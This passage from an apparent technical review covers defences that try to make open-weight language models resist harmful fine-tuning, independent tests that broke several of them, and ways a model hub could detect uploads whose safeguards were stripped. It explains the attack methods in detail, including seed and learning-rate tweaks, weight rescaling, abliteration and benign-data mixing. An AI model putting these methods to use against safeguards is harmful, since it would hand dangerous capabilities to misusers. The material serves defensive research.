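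TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The TAR model also had a lower conversation score before any attack, 6.3 compared with 8.1. Suppressing answers to a defined set of biology questions appears to be easier than making general refusal last.

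TAR takes a lot of compute because every round includes several short training runs. *AntiDote*, by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, replaces these runs with a second neural network that takes the defended model's activations as input and generates a malicious low-rank adapter for it. In alternating steps, the second network learns to generate more damaging adapters, and the model learns to keep preferring safe answers with those adapters attached. To preserve its general ability, the model also trains separately on ordinary tasks without an adapter.

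Sanyal and colleagues report that AntiDote was up to 27.4% more robust than earlier defences and reduced general ability by less than 0.5%. They tested ten models of up to 27 billion parameters. However, their 52 attacks include jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying without changing its weights. The overall figure therefore combines resistance to tampering with resistance to jailbreaks.

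Developers can use the same template for self-destruction by changing what R penalises. Zloczower and colleagues describe CTRAP as simulating a single step of harmful fine-tuning, then training the resulting model to output a fixed error token in response to ordinary dialogue. The released model behaves normally, but the developer hopes that real harmful fine-tuning will push it towards this useless state.

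### Tying harmful progress to general damage

The fourth template links the two kinds of loss without simulating an attack:

L₄(θ) = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_harm, D_cap)

D_harm is a set of harmful examples, D_cap is a set of benign ones, and L_couple is low when training on the harmful set would damage performance on the benign set. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, use this approach in a method called SEAM. Their coupling term is the cosine of the angle between the harmful gradient, g_h, and the benign gradient, g_b:

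cos(g_h, g_b) = (g_h · g_b) / (‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖)

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are directly opposed. SEAM trains the model to make the cosine as negative as possible, so a step that improves harmful answers makes benign answers worse.

Suppose both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.8. An attacker takes one step of size 0.1 to reduce the harmful loss, changing the weights from θ to θ − 0.1g_h. The benign loss changes by approximately:

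−0.1 × (g_h · g_b) = −0.1 × (1 × 1 × −0.8) = +0.08

The harmful loss falls by about 0.1 in the same step, so most of the attacker's improvement comes with damage to the model's general ability. If the gradients had been at right angles, the benign loss would have barely changed.

This first-order estimate treats the loss as a straight slope. It is accurate only close to the released weights, because the slope changes as the weights move. If the benign loss had a curvature of 4 along the attacker's path, the same step would add another ½ × 0.1² × 4 = 0.02 to it. The gradients at the new position would also have different lengths and a different angle between them. The developer trained the −0.8 into the model at and around the released weights, and nothing maintains that angle after hundreds of steps. Multiplying 0.08 by the number of steps would therefore not correctly predict the total damage.

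In the example, the attacker could instead add 0.8 of the benign gradient to the harmful one and step against the sum. To first order, the benign loss would then stay the same, while the harmful loss would fall by 0.1 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.036, about a third of the original rate. Gradients that are opposed, but not exactly opposite, therefore slow a careful attacker without forcing them to damage the model.

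To train a model with SEAM, Wang and colleagues collected 4,000 harmful examples and 4,000 benign ones, then created a third set by replacing the harmful answers with refusals written by GPT-4o. Each of the 500 training steps is meant to make the harmful and benign gradients more opposed, make the model worse at predicting harmful answers, and train it on the refusals. Because the model starts out worse at predicting harmful answers, an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps, and the extra steps do more damage to the model.

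Computing exactly how the weights affect the cosine would require the second derivatives of the loss. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a full table of these would have about 49 billion billion entries. Wang and colleagues instead compute each gradient twice, at the current weights and at slightly shifted weights, and use the difference as an estimate.

They then attacked Llama-2 7B with 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps at several learning rates, which control the size of each step. The table shows their own results, averaged over 20 repetitions. Capability is the average score on four standard tests.

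| Learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Capability, undefended | Capability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 2.6% | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 3.1% | 50.6% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 5.5% | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 26.6% |

At low learning rates, the SEAM model mostly continued to refuse. At the two highest, it produced strings of disconnected words and scored close to chance on some capability tests. Before any attack, it scored 50.8% on capability, almost the same as the undefended model's 51.6%, and it could learn benign tasks about as well as that model. SEAM therefore impaired ordinary use far less than TAR did in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, although the two teams used different models and benchmarks.

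Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10% while capability stays above 30%. None of the attacks in the table succeeds by this standard, but two of their attacks on newer models do. One left a SEAM-defended 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with 17.5% harmfulness and 40.4% capability, and the other left an 8-billion-parameter version with 12.6% and 35.5%. SEAM still reduced harmfulness considerably, since the undefended versions reached 77.4% and 78.0% under the same attacks.

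The team also tested attacks that try to preserve the model's general ability. When only a fifth of the training data was harmful and the rest was benign, the SEAM model kept a capability of 50.8%, and its harmfulness reached 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. The model did not destroy itself in that test, but harmful training made little progress. Harmfulness also stayed below 10% when the team added a benign term to the attacker's loss with a weight of up to 0.2. Real gradients differ in length, so this weight is not directly comparable with the 0.8 in the worked example, but an attacker could easily try larger weights.

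SDD creates a similar link through its training data. According to Zloczower and colleagues, it trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant benign text. An attacker who wants relevant answers must undo this training, and undoing it is meant to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

One weakness of self-destruction, however well it works, is that only training the model triggers it. Wang and colleagues tried abliteration, which needs no training, and it succeeded 98% of the time on the SEAM model and 99% on the undefended one. Fine-tuning the SEAM model on 500 more varied refusals reduced the success rate to 36%, so a developer would need to combine SEAM with a separate defence against abliteration.

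The other weakness is that the attacker keeps the original download. Wang and colleagues found a destroyed model very hard to repair. Training one on 10,000 examples for 50 passes raised its capability only from 24.5% to 25.8%. But instead of repairing the broken copy, an attacker can delete it and start again from the original with a lower learning rate or different data. They lose one failed run, which may be a small loss. This defence might discourage someone who gives up easily, but other researchers have since found that longer training erodes most of the defences they tested.

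### Locks that slow all training

Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues (2025) proposed a different kind of obstacle in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*. Any weight matrix W can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V rotate a list of numbers and Σ stretches it by different amounts, called singular values, in different directions. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes a version in which the developer greatly increases the singular values, then inserts another matrix that compensates for the change. The model gives almost exactly the same answers as before, but its loss curves much more sharply as the weights change.

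Sharp curvature forces an attacker to take small steps. If the loss is ½cx², where c is the curvature and x is the distance from the best value, a training step of size η changes x to (1 − ηc)x. The distance therefore grows with every step if η is larger than 2/c. With a curvature of 1,000, the attacker must keep η below 0.002. It then takes about 350 steps to halve the distance in another direction where the curvature is 1.

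The lock does not depend on what the training data contains, so it makes no use of a harmful signature and would also slow down a hospital fine-tuning the model on discharge letters. It can also be removed in principle. No other operation comes between the enlarged matrix and the matrix that compensates for it, so an attacker who recognises the pair can multiply them together and recover the original weights.

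### Gates and hardware keys

The "Unidirectional Safety Gate", proposed in August 2026, comes closer to putting a detector inside the model. Its primary source is *Gradient Immunity*, which adds two fixed layers after the model's last ordinary layer. If h is the list of activations reaching the gate and W is a fixed matrix, the first of the added layers outputs:

(hWhᵀ)h

The part in brackets is a single number, so this layer only stretches or shrinks h. The next layer reverses the change, so the model's answers stay the same. During training, however, every term in the gate's gradient contains hW or hWᵀ. The developer chooses a symmetric W that makes both close to zero for known harmful examples, so almost no gradient from those examples reaches the rest of the model.

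Suppose activations contained just two numbers and harmful examples always produced (1, 0). A matrix that keeps only the second number would turn this into (0, 0) and block the gradient. A benign activation of (0.6, 0.8) would become (0, 0.8), and its gradient would get through. Activations from real harmful examples vary more, and in the paper's tests an exact W exists for only a few dozen examples. The working version therefore divides the length of hW by the length of h and blocks the gradient whenever this ratio is at or below a fixed threshold.

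In the paper's tests, harmful fine-tuning raised the success rate of harmful requests on an undefended Llama-3.1 8B from 1% to 74%. With the gate, the rate stayed at 1%. But the researchers had set the threshold high enough to block every harmful example that the simulated attacker used. The layers before the gate received no gradient from those examples, so the fine-tuning could not change those layers. The test therefore did not cover harmful examples that get past the gate, which are its known weakness. On the hardest dataset, the same threshold blocked 21% of safe examples for one model and 31% for the other.

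An attacker with ordinary open weights could remove the gate. Its two layers cancel each other out, so deleting both leaves a working model with normal gradients. *Gradient Immunity* therefore assumes a partially protected release, in which most weights are open but the developer keeps the gate in place by freezing it, encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring computations. Freezing offers little protection by itself, because an attacker can override it in software.

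A developer could protect a model much more strongly by encrypting some of its weights and keeping the key in a secure chip, which would decrypt them only for approved computations. Unlike Vaccine, TAR or SEAM, this would allow enforcement after release, because the chip could block an altered model from running. It could prevent some attacks for as long as the chip remained secure. But users could no longer read and change every parameter or run the model on any machine, so the model would not be open-weight in the usual sense.

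The protected part would also have to be hard to replace. If it were a small gate, an attacker could try to bypass it or train a substitute using the readable weights around it. *Gradient Immunity* excludes these attacks from its threat model on the grounds that they would take substantially more resources than ordinary fine-tuning.

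## Do these built-in defences last when the attacker controls the training?

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against. Once the weights are public, the attacker makes that choice, so tests by other teams are a better guide to how long a defence lasts.

### Small changes that defeated RepNoise and TAR

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran early tests of this kind on two models. One was Llama-2 7B defended with RepNoise, and the other was Llama-3 8B after TAR had suppressed its biosecurity knowledge. They mostly used attacks that the developers claimed their defences could withstand, and changed small details.

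RepNoise's original test code presented the training examples in the same order every time, so it always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. An attacker needs only one good run. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. They also repeated three attacks that TAR had seemed to resist fully or in part. For each attack, the best of five runs raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions from about 25%, the level of guessing, to more than 60%.

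Attacks on both models also succeeded more consistently when the team used Hugging Face's standard training program instead of the developers' own. TAR's defence depended partly on instability at the start of training, when the first few gradients were so large that they seemed to disrupt the weights and break the model. When the team raised the learning rate gradually over 100 steps instead of 30, then lowered it again, the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time.

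The most revealing attacks changed the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. Fine-tuning the TAR model on biology text that its developers had wanted it to retain largely restored its accuracy on the weapons-relevant questions. Neither dataset was supposed to contain the missing information, so the weights probably still held much of it. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that unlearning methods more generally have this weakness, and that attackers can reverse them by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples.

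Both defences' developers have acknowledged that results vary between runs. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack on TAR five times and found that it made little progress for 500 steps, after which the runs diverged. They traced part of the problem to data-loading software that had overridden their random seeds, the numbers that determine how the data is shuffled. Rosati and colleagues reported that, at the same learning rate, RepNoise withstood three passes through the harmful data with one seed but failed within a single pass with another. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 for three attacks on RepNoise that differed only in their seed. A single published score for RepNoise is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against an attacker.

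### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues kept the attack the same but ran it for longer. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to each of four chat models (Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Zephyr 7B). They then trained every defended model on 9,000 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Each run made three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps. They used three learning rates, which gave 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended models for comparison.

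The researchers saved 21 copies of the model during each run. Each copy answered 1,000 other harmful prompts, and a separate model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it was for the request. The researchers also measured general ability with 600 questions from four standard tests.

All 72 defended models were more harmful after the attack than at release, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. With Vaccine on Llama-2 at that rate, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while accuracy on the general questions rose from 45.1% to 53.7%. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the training data, after about as much training as the undefended model needed, so the defences in those runs seem to have delayed the attacker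 very little.

A model can end more harmful than at release and still have changed very little, though, and the smallest increase was only 0.022. VAA, which concentrates its safety training on the examples a model handles worst, did much better on Zephyr, keeping harmfulness to 0.069 or less at every learning rate. But this version of Zephyr answered only 42.5% of the general questions correctly before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model, and few developers would want to release a model that had lost so much ability.

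In other runs the attacker recovered harmful behaviour but damaged the model. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness reached 0.363 at the highest learning rate and then fell back to 0.241, while general accuracy dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%. CTRAP is meant to make a model collapse under harmful training, but it did far less damage to Zephyr. Harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and accuracy fell from 57.4% to 50.1%, a loss many attackers would probably accept.

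The experiment used one random seed, one dataset and one training objective, and did not include RepNoise, TAR or SEAM. A repeat could change the result for a particular defence, but repeats would be unlikely to reverse the pattern across 72 runs. The attack was also simple. A real attacker could mix in benign data to protect the model's abilities, or tailor the training to the defence. VAA on Zephyr might also have failed if training had continued beyond three passes.

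### Searching for the strongest attack

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker more freedom in *TamperBench*. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks. Eight change the weights, including two that use only harmless data, and the ninth alters the model's internal representations while it runs. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers, as long as the model lost no more than a tenth of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. Without this limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the exam, down from the original model's 59%.

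Every model's harmfulness rose above 0.74 on the same 0-to-1 scale under at least one attack. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful requests worded as jailbreaks, produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models. Larger models were no safer in a smaller follow-up test, where training on 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3 70B to 0.93.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3 8B with published defences. TAR reduced the worst-case harmfulness score from 0.88 for the undefended model to about 0.76. However, before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the exam, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of this loss came from failing to follow the answer format and the rest from wrong answers. A model this weak may seem less harmful partly because it answers most things badly. Another defence,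 CRL, kept the model's exam score but reduced the worst-case harmfulness score by only 0.01.

Ordinary differences between models also had modest effects. Qwen3 models with chat and safety training were somewhat harder to tamper with than their base versions. After malicious attacks, average harmfulness was 0.76 for Qwen3-4B and 0.84 for its base version. With Llama 3, the chat versions were easier to tamper with, apparently because they gave better answers once they stopped refusing.

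Hossain and colleagues also built 21 defended models by applying seven defences to three models. After malicious attacks, average harmfulness with four of the defences, including Booster and SDD, was within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The team then tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, and tuned two of the defences against it. A tuned version of Booster cut harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. Under the full attack, however, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every tuned defence. Such a defence might protect a company whose training data contains a few bad examples, but it would hardly slow someone trying to remove the safeguards.

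Attackers may not need to train the model at all. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that safeguards designed to resist harmful training were still vulnerable to manipulating prompts and to removing refusal from a model's activations.

### Scoring the whole run

*TamperBench* reports the most harmful usable model an attacker can get, which does not show how long the attack took. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a cumulative measure. At each step t of an attack, they multiply a safety score by a capability score, and then add up the results over the whole run of T steps:

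TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt

Safety is the share of biosecurity questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The score is the product of the two, so a model scores well only if it is both safe and capable. The published scores are all below 1, so they appear to be averages over the run.

Suppose two models start with a safety score of 0.75 and a capability score of 0.6, a product of 0.45. During a 500-step attack, safety falls to 0.35 in both while capability stays the same, so both end with a product of 0.21. Safety falls after 400 steps in the first model and after only 50 in the second. A score taken only at the end would be the same for both, but the product averaged over the run is 0.40 for the first and 0.23 for the second.

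Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked 11 models this way. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, although it had no special defence against tampering. A Llama-3 8B model defended with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during safety training, scored 0.321. The undefended Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.316, a difference too small to mean much because each test had only 100 questions. The TAR model came last, at 0.145, because its capability was so low throughout the attack. A high score doesn't necessarily indicate a durable defence, since a model can get one by doing well on general tests and having had little hazardous knowledge before the attack.

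The cumulative score is useful for comparing how long defences delay an attacker. But an attacker who saves copies of the model during training can keep the best one, however long the delay. To judge the final danger, a developer still needs a worst-case search like the one in *TamperBench*.

### What the defences cost legitimate users

A defence's side effects reach everyone who downloads the model, including the great majority who never attack it. Qi and colleagues found that the updated TAR model had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions, and that its performance fell across a wider range of tasks than its developers had tested. A laboratory that wanted to fine-tune it on biology papers would start with a model that is bad at biology, and might face the same instability in the first training steps as an attacker.

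Some of the defences that Hossain and colleagues applied did even more damage. Targeted Vaccine and CTRL cut the Llama models' exam scores from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%. Careful tuning can reduce the loss. Booster lowered Llama-3 8B Instruct's score by 14 percentage points at first, but by only 8 after the team adjusted its settings. Because these figures come from a general exam, they give only a rough idea of how well a defended model would learn a customer's own task.

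Built-in defences can also help legitimate users, who may weaken a model's safeguards by accident. In *TamperBench*, the undefended Llama-3 8B Instruct had an average harmfulness of 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data, compared with 0.26 for the model defended with CRL. Qi and colleagues count protection against such accidents as real progress, provided that developers do not present it as protection against attackers.

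### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these defences begin with a model that has already learned from hazardous text. A developer can instead remove this text from the pre-training data, the huge collection of documents from which a model first learns language. Casper and colleagues note that a model also learns most of its core knowledge from this data.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to test this approach. They used a language model to compile a list of terms from 24,453 papers related to biological threats, then searched every training document for those terms. In the strictest version, they removed any document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the main training documents. In a milder version, they ran a small classifier on some of the flagged documents and kept those it classed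 as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the threat-related papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of this training, more than ten times what earlier defences applied after pre-training had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

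Filtering needs no harmful fine-tuning signature, because the developer has to recognise hazardous documents but doesn't have to predict what an attacker's gradients, activations or weight changes will look like. The attack is difficult because the attacker has to teach the model something it never learned, whichever optimiser or learning rate they choose.

Later results differ on how large the advantage is. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, models trained with individual medical words filtered out needed 13 times as much fine-tuning data to recover the knowledge as models that had undergone a standard unlearning method. Models trained with whole documents filtered out needed only 1.5 times as much as the unlearned models.

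In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the documents that a filter removes. After every 50 steps of normal pre-training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of these documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text an attacker then needed to make each model predict such text as well as one trained without filtering.

| Defence | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
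|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER made the attacker's task about 20 times larger, with little effect on general text but some loss in biology. Yet the 2.09 million tokens the attacker then needed are only 0.01% of the pre-training data, or about 64 training steps of the size O'Brien and colleagues used. The two results are not directly comparable, because predicting medical text tests something different from answering questions about biological threats. Still, Glarou and Jaggi found that an attacker with a small budget could overcome every method they tested.

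Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise a more fundamental challenge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They point out that a model can know nothing about a task and still learn it immediately. Suppose each question is a number *X*, either 1 or −1, and the right answer is *X* itself. A model that answers *aX*, with *a* starting at 0, always answers 0, whatever the question. Its loss is ½(*a* − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at *a* = 0, so one training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1 and makes every answer right.

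They also showed that an attacker can change how fast a real model learns without changing its answers. Part of a language model multiplies numbers called queries by others called keys to determine which words to attend to. If the attacker multiplies the query weights by α and divides the key weights by α, each product stays the same. But under plain gradient descent, the effective training step becomes α² times smaller for the queries and α² times larger for the keys, a factor of 64 when α = 8.

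The team tried this on the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*, training them on biosecurity questions for 293 steps. The table shows average accuracy over three seeds and, for speed, the median number of steps.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Steps to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
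| Filtered, rescaled with α = 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled with α = 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling let the filtered model learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. It also made the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one, although nobody had removed anything from its training data. The results don't quite support Rosati and colleagues' suggestion that filtering may do little or nothing for tamper resistance. On new questions, which test knowledge better than questions the model has trained on, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one. The runs were short and used plain gradient descent, and the effect may differ with the optimisers that attackers normally use. But the experiment shows that a slow attack doesn't prove that knowledge is missing, and that developers should test filtered models against attackers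 who rescale the weights first.

An attacker can also get around filtering without any training, by supplying the missing information at run time. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models the scientific abstracts that contained the answers. The filtered models performed well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. The team notes that someone who can find the right documents may gain less from the model's help.

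Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It can keep out specialised facts, but it did not reliably stop models from producing abusive text or trying to comply with harmful requests, neither of which depends much on rare knowledge. Bengio and colleagues point out that the coding skills useful to programmers also help with cyberattacks, so a developer could not filter them out without losing much of the product's value.

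### What a delay is worth

Qi and colleagues compare the limited durability of these defences to the ratings of safes. A safe rated TL-15 withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, which is useful if an alarm brings someone within that time. When an attacker trains a downloaded model at home, nobody is alerted or comes to stop them, so the extra time helps only if it makes the attacker give up or if others use it to prepare.

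Computing time alone will deter few people. The *Deep Ignorance* attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which would cost $170 even at $5 an hour for each processor. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more for little extra money. Skill may also become less of an obstacle. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that, if an attacker has an AI model that can do the engineering, the protection from tamper resistance depends largely on how much it raises the cost of an attack.

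Data could be a bigger obstacle. The papers used in these attacks came from a research project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and that material is a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. Someone who wanted to teach a filtered model actual weapons knowledge would need expertise to select the documents and check the results. This could stop a lone amateur who hoped the model would supply that expertise. It would matter much less to a government or a well-funded group with its own scientists, although O'Brien and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how good the data has to be.

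Making an attack more expensive also protects the public only while each attacker has to pay for it. Suppose 10,000 people want a stripped model, and a defence raises the cost of making one from $10 to $1,000. Nearly all of them might give up, but if one person pays the $1,000 and uploads the result, the other 9,999 can download it. The delay therefore depends on the most capable person who is willing to share, not on the average attacker. Sharing a successful recipe or a well-chosen dataset can have a similar effect, since others can reuse it on the next model.

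Filtering may hold up better here than defending refusals. People who publish uncensored models mostly want a model that doesn't refuse, and they can make one from a filtered model without teaching it any biology. The copies they share would still lack the hazardous knowledge, which would become widely available only if someone taught it to the model and published the result.

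## Can a model hub detect uploaded models whose safeguards have been removed?

People who remove a model's safeguards and want others to use the model usually upload it to a model hub. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) found that Hugging Face acted against an uncensored model only after a user reported it. A hub could look for these models itself by reading their descriptions, testing their behaviour or examining their weights.

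### Names, tags and declared origins

The easiest method is to search names and descriptions, because uploaders usually want people to find their models and many advertise what they removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a search of Hugging Face that used 55 terms, some of them in Chinese or Japanese, and added everything published by 15 prolific accounts. The search produced 17,727 candidates, of which GPT-5 rejected 30.3% as false hits. The rest comprised 3,471 original uncensored models and a larger number of copies and related files. The company didn't check GPT-5's decisions against human judgements, so the true share of false hits could be different.

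Descriptions are also sometimes incomplete. About a fifth of the originals that 10a Labs found included no indication of how their makers had removed the safeguards. For 6.3% of all entries, the company could not tell which model the upload was based on.

Lin and colleagues measured how well a hub could identify uncensored models from their descriptions. They assembled 2,436 models, half uncensored and half safety-trained models from companies and other official organisations. Searching for words such as "uncensored" classified 74% of them correctly. Asking a language model to read each description raised this to 85%.

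Lin and colleagues did much better by also using the links between uploads. For example, the description of a model called ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B doesn't mention safeguards, but it names a training dataset known to contain harmful answers. They built a graph connecting each model to the models and datasets it came from, then trained a neural network to pass information along these connections. This classified almost 99% of the models correctly. Among 17,104 models they had collected, the method identified 11,598 as uncensored, and all 84 that they picked at random and tested were uncensored.

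A hub would probably do worse than 99% in practice. Lin and colleagues took the correct labels for their test from the models' own descriptions and from a directory of uncensored models, so the test mostly covered models whose status was already public. The graph would contain little information about a stripped model uploaded under an innocuous name with no datasets listed. The researchers' definition is also broader than "stripped" because it includes models that never had safety training, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1.

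### Testing what the model does

A hub can check an uploaded model's description by sending the model harmful prompts and counting how many it refuses. Lin and colleagues used 55 prompts covering 11 kinds of harm. Uncensored models answered 69% of them without refusing, compared with 23% for censored models.

Those averages hide a lot of variation among ordinary models. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* reports a test of 14 models on 20 harmful prompts. Google's Gemma-2-9b-it complied with 5% of them, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 57%, with its original safety training intact. A hub that flagged every model that complied with more than 50% of the prompts would flag Meta's own release. Comparing each upload with the model it came from would work better.

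Behavioural tests have other drawbacks. They cover only the harms someone thought to include, and a model can refuse the prompts in a public benchmark while complying with others. The hub also has to generate harmful answers to judge them. The 20-prompt test left out a category of sexual content because some prompts in that category came too close to child abuse material.

A hub might therefore prefer to examine the model's internal activations. The same paper introduces a scanner called AMS, which does this without generating text. It gives the model pairs of similar prompts, such as a request for malware that steals personal data and a request for a program that organises personal files. It measures how far apart the activations for the harmful and harmless prompts are, in standard deviations, and the model passes if the separation is above 3.5. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre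 graphics processor, while the 20-prompt test takes another two to three minutes.

AMS gave very low scores to models that had never had safety training and to two uncensored fine-tunes called Dolphin. But it passed DarkIdol, the fine-tune whose refusal direction had stayed intact, and an abliterated Gemma model that complied with every harmful prompt. When the researcher classified each of the 14 models using thresholds set on the other 13, AMS got 10 right. The scores also depended heavily on the choice of prompts. For 62% of the measurements, the margin of error included the 3.5 threshold.

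A scan of a single model can reveal that its safeguards are weak, but to find out whether somebody removed them, a hub has to examine the original model too. For example, AMS gave Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 a score of only 1.4, and the model complied with 95% of the harmful prompts. A user would want to know this, but nobody had removed the model's safeguards, because its developer had released it that way.

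### Comparing an upload with its original

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* describes an audit that compares an uploaded model with the original. It measures how much of the original's refusal signal remains in the upload's activations and how concentrated the change in the weights is.

For the activations, the auditor uses 500 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Each harmless prompt covers a similar topic to its harmful partner and starts with the same verb, so that the difference reflects refusal and not the wording. The auditor runs the original model on these prompts and finds the refusal direction at each layer. They then compute a gap for both models:

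gap(M) = average over layers of (h − b) · r

Here h is model M's average activation on the harmful prompts at a given layer, b is its average on the harmless ones, and r is the original's refusal direction at that layer, scaled to length one. The average covers the middle third of the layers. The signal is the ratio of the two gaps:

ρ = gap(upload) / gap(original)

Suppose each model had one layer, each activation had two numbers, and the refusal direction was (1, 0). If the original's activations averaged (5, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones, its gap would be 4. If the upload's averaged (1.6, 2) and (1, 1), its gap would be 0.6, so ρ = 0.6 / 4 = 0.15. The upload would have lost 85% of the original's separation along the refusal direction. For a model whose refusals are intact, ρ is close to 1.

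For the weights, the auditor subtracts the upload's matrices from the original's and calculates the singular values of the difference, which show how strongly the change acts in different directions. The signal is the share carried by the largest one:

ΔW = W_original − W_upload

E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

The auditor averages this share over the two matrices in each middle layer whose outputs are added to the model's running activations. One is at the end of the attention step, and the other is at the end of the processing step that follows it.

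Standard abliteration gives an E₁ of 1, where E₁ is the largest squared singular value of the weight change divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. Abliteration replaces a weight matrix W with W − rrᵀW. The subtracted term acts in only one direction, so all its singular values except the first are zero. Ordinary fine-tuning usually spreads its changes across more directions. If the singular values of a change were 2, 2, 1 and 1, E₁ would be 4 / (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 0.4.

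The weight signal comes from WeightWatch, which *Watch the Weights* introduced for a purpose other than screening uploads, namely monitoring a model while people use it. WeightWatch takes the 20 strongest directions from each of these matrices and flags any prompt that pushes the activations unusually far along one of them. In tests on models with backdoors, it flagged 56% to 100% of the prompts that contained the hidden trigger and about 1% or less of ordinary prompts. It also flagged 36% to 95% of questions on topics that developers had tried to make a model forget.

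That kind of monitoring suits a company that runs models for customers, since it needs a steady flow of prompts to establish what is normal. A hub mostly stores files, so the audit uses only the singular values, which lets the hub calculate E₁ without running either model. Ignoring the directions that go with those values discards the information about what the change does.

### Adding the signals together

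The two signals have different scales, so the audit standardises them before adding them:

s = z(−ρ) + z(E₁)

To calculate z, the auditor subtracts the average for a reference group of models and divides by the group's standard deviation. The minus sign makes a small gap count as suspicious. The table applies this to four invented uploads. In this example, the reference group has an average ρ of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and an average E₁ of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The hub flags any total above 0.

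| Upload | ρ | E₁ | z(−ρ) | z(E₁) | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
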